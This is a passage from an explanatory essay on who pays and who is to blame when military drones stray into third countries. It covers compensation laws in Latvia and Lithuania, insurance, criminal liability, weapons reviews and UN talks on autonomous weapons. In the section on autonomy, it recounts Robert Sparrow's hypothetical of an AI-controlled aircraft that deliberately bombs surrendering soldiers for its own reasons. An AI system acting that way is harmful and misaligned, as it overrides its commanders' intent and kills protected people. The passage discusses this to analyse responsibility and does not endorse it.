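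A government can also pay without admitting that it broke the law. The United States did this in 1996, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. Ukraine could pay for a Latvian oil tank in the same way, without settling whether Russian spoofing was responsible.

A treaty could remove the question of fault by making the launching state liable for any damage its drones cause. A 1972 convention already does this for damage that space objects cause on the ground. Canada relied partly on it after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over its territory in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. No similar treaty covers military drones, and the 1952 convention on damage by foreign aircraft excludes military ones. Under such a treaty, the launching state would pay first and could then try to recover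 the money from whoever had jammed its drone. Victims would be much better off, but Ukraine would end up paying for damage its drones caused because of Russian spoofing.

### Who has paid since 2022

The people who have paid so far are mostly insurers, taxpayers and donors in the countries where the drones came down.

Standard home insurance in Latvia doesn't cover damage from a military drone, whoever owns the drone. Janis Abashins, the head of the Latvian insurers' association, said in bb.lv's *What happens if a military drone damages a house in Latvia* (2026) that insurers almost everywhere exclude war and similar events, and that cover for military risks is available mainly to large companies. The owner of the Rēzekne oil depot said the damage there was minor and its insurer would pay for it. But the owner decided not to reopen the site because it couldn't guarantee its employees' safety,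 according to bb.lv's *The oil depot in Rezekne affected by drone strikes will not resume* (2026). The closure may well cost the owner more in lost business than the damage to the tanks.

Parliament responded in June by changing the civil defence law so that the state compensates people for such losses (15min's *Latvijos parlamentas priėmė pataisas dėl kompensacijų už karinių incidentų nulemtus nuostolius*). The scheme took effect in July. It is the country's first common procedure for damage from military incidents in peacetime, including those involving foreign drones, according to nra.lv's *Valsts kompensēs miera laika militāru incidentu radītos zaudējumus* (2026).

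Lithuania's parliament began work in June on a bill to make the state pay for damage that the Lithuanian army or its NATO allies cause by lawfully using force, European Pravda reported. The bill would cover the damage if, for example, a missile missed a drone and hit a house. Payments could be spread over up to ten years, and the scheme was due to start in August, subject to one more vote (InternetUA).

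In September Swedbank extended its home insurance in all three Baltic states to cover damage from war and military action, according to the Ukrainian outlet DSnews. This reversed what Abashins had called standard practice in May.

The drone that hit the Auvere power plant in Estonia damaged a chimney but didn't interrupt electricity transmission. The state energy group Eesti Energia owns the plant, so the public pays for any repairs that insurance doesn't cover. Estonia would have trouble recovering that money from anyone else, because its prosecutors could not establish the drone's origin.

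**Romania.** The family whose flat burned in Galați is to get a new one from a private donor, Romina Gingașu, the Romanian wife of the Italian billionaire Piero Ferrari, according to the city's mayor (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Family displaced by Russian drone crash to receive new apartment*). Russia denied responsibility, so there was no prospect of an offer like the one Belgium received within a day.

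After the missile hit the house in Wyryki, the Polish government promised to help with rebuilding. The deaths at Przewodów are harder to resolve between states, because President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said at the time that he was certain the missile there wasn't Ukrainian.

State compensation schemes are useful because they pay victims without waiting for an investigation, but they also weaken the pressure to find out who was responsible. A government that has paid to repair a damaged roof can still claim the money from another state, but it has less need to.

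### Commanders, operators, programmers and makers

Criminal liability requires much more than state responsibility, because a court has to find a particular person at fault. For most war crimes, prosecutors must prove intent. A Ukrainian crew that aimed at Primorsk didn't intend to hit Latvia, and a Russian crew that jammed signals to protect a port may not have either. Soldiers also generally have immunity in foreign courts for official acts, with war crimes as the main exception.

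If a Russian crew knowingly steered an armed drone into a block of flats, the crew and whoever gave the order could be guilty of murder or a war crime. Schmitt and Klonowska think that diverting a drone to cause harm would itself start an armed conflict between Russia and the country it hit, and the laws of war would then apply between them. They don't think an accidental diversion would start an armed conflict.

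Under command responsibility, commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This rule rarely applies to a stray drone because a drone can't commit a crime, and if no soldier committed one, the commander isn't liable under it. Their own army could still discipline them for careless planning, as India did after its missile landed in Pakistan.

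The drone's designers are even harder to hold responsible. A programmer who wrote code knowing it would send drones into Latvia could be an accomplice, but ordinary bugs aren't crimes. A victim could try to sue the manufacturer but would have to show that the drone was defective. That could be difficult if the drone accepted a well-made false signal, because it may have worked as designed.

### Does autonomy leave nobody to blame?

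The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that sufficiently autonomous weapons would leave nobody we could fairly blame. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict what a machine that learns will choose to do. The commander ordered the mission but didn't control its choice of target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, Sparrow argues, because it can't suffer.

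Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. If the premise is right and nobody can be held responsible for the deaths such weapons cause, using them is wrong even when they work well.

The usual argument for holding the commander responsible is that they chose to use the weapon knowing that its behaviour was uncertain, so they can't excuse themselves by saying that it chose the target. Marcus Schulzke argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that commanders and developers share responsibility because they set the limits within which a machine acts. A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty.

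I think the reply is mostly right about the drones of 2026. 

Sparrow was writing about machines that act for their own reasons, unlike software that scores pictures of oil tanks. The makers of such software can measure its error rate. A commander who sends it across a border with that rate known risks other people's lives, and we can fairly blame the commander if the risk is unreasonable.

But both sides of this debate assume that we know what happened. Sparrow's responsibility gap remains even when every fact is known, whereas the gap after most stray drone incidents comes from missing facts. It can arise even when the drone's software is no more advanced than an autopilot. If investigators can't show intent or cause, they can't blame an individual under either view. Command responsibility fails because nobody can identify a crime. State responsibility is easier to establish because a breach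 of sovereignty requires no intent, but it still requires proof of whose drone it was or who diverted it.

### Weapons reviews and the UN talks

States are supposed to catch some of these problems before they use a weapon. Article 36 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol. For a long-range drone, reviewers should ask whether a crew can direct it at a specific military target and what it does when it can no longer determine its position. If an update lets the drone select targets, they should review it again.

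States conduct these weapons reviews in private, and no outside body checks them. Reviewers also concentrate on a weapon's expected use, so a drone could pass because it reliably hits refineries in Russia, even if nobody has tested what it does when it strays over Latvia.

Governments have discussed special rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 5 September 2026, an expert group finished three years of work with a final report that Human Rights Watch (2026) called significantly watered down. The group's 128 countries did agree on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

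On 21 November the convention's members agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draw them up. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The members left open whether the rules would be binding.

Most stray drones would fall outside such rules. The usual definition, according to SIPRI, covers weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A Geran-2 or AN-196 that flies to stored coordinates doesn't select its target, even if it uses a camera to navigate. A Geran-2 that homes in on any radar it detects probably would meet the definition. So would the Rēzekne drones if they selected the oil tanks themselves, which Latvia's foreign minister has denied.

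Drafts from 2024 and 2025 would have had states limit where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates, and mentioned self-destruction and self-deactivation as ways to do it. Those limits could make a stray drone less dangerous if it can determine its location. The drafts dealt with how armies use such weapons and included no way to compensate a third country, so Latvia would still have to base a claim on the general law of state responsibility.
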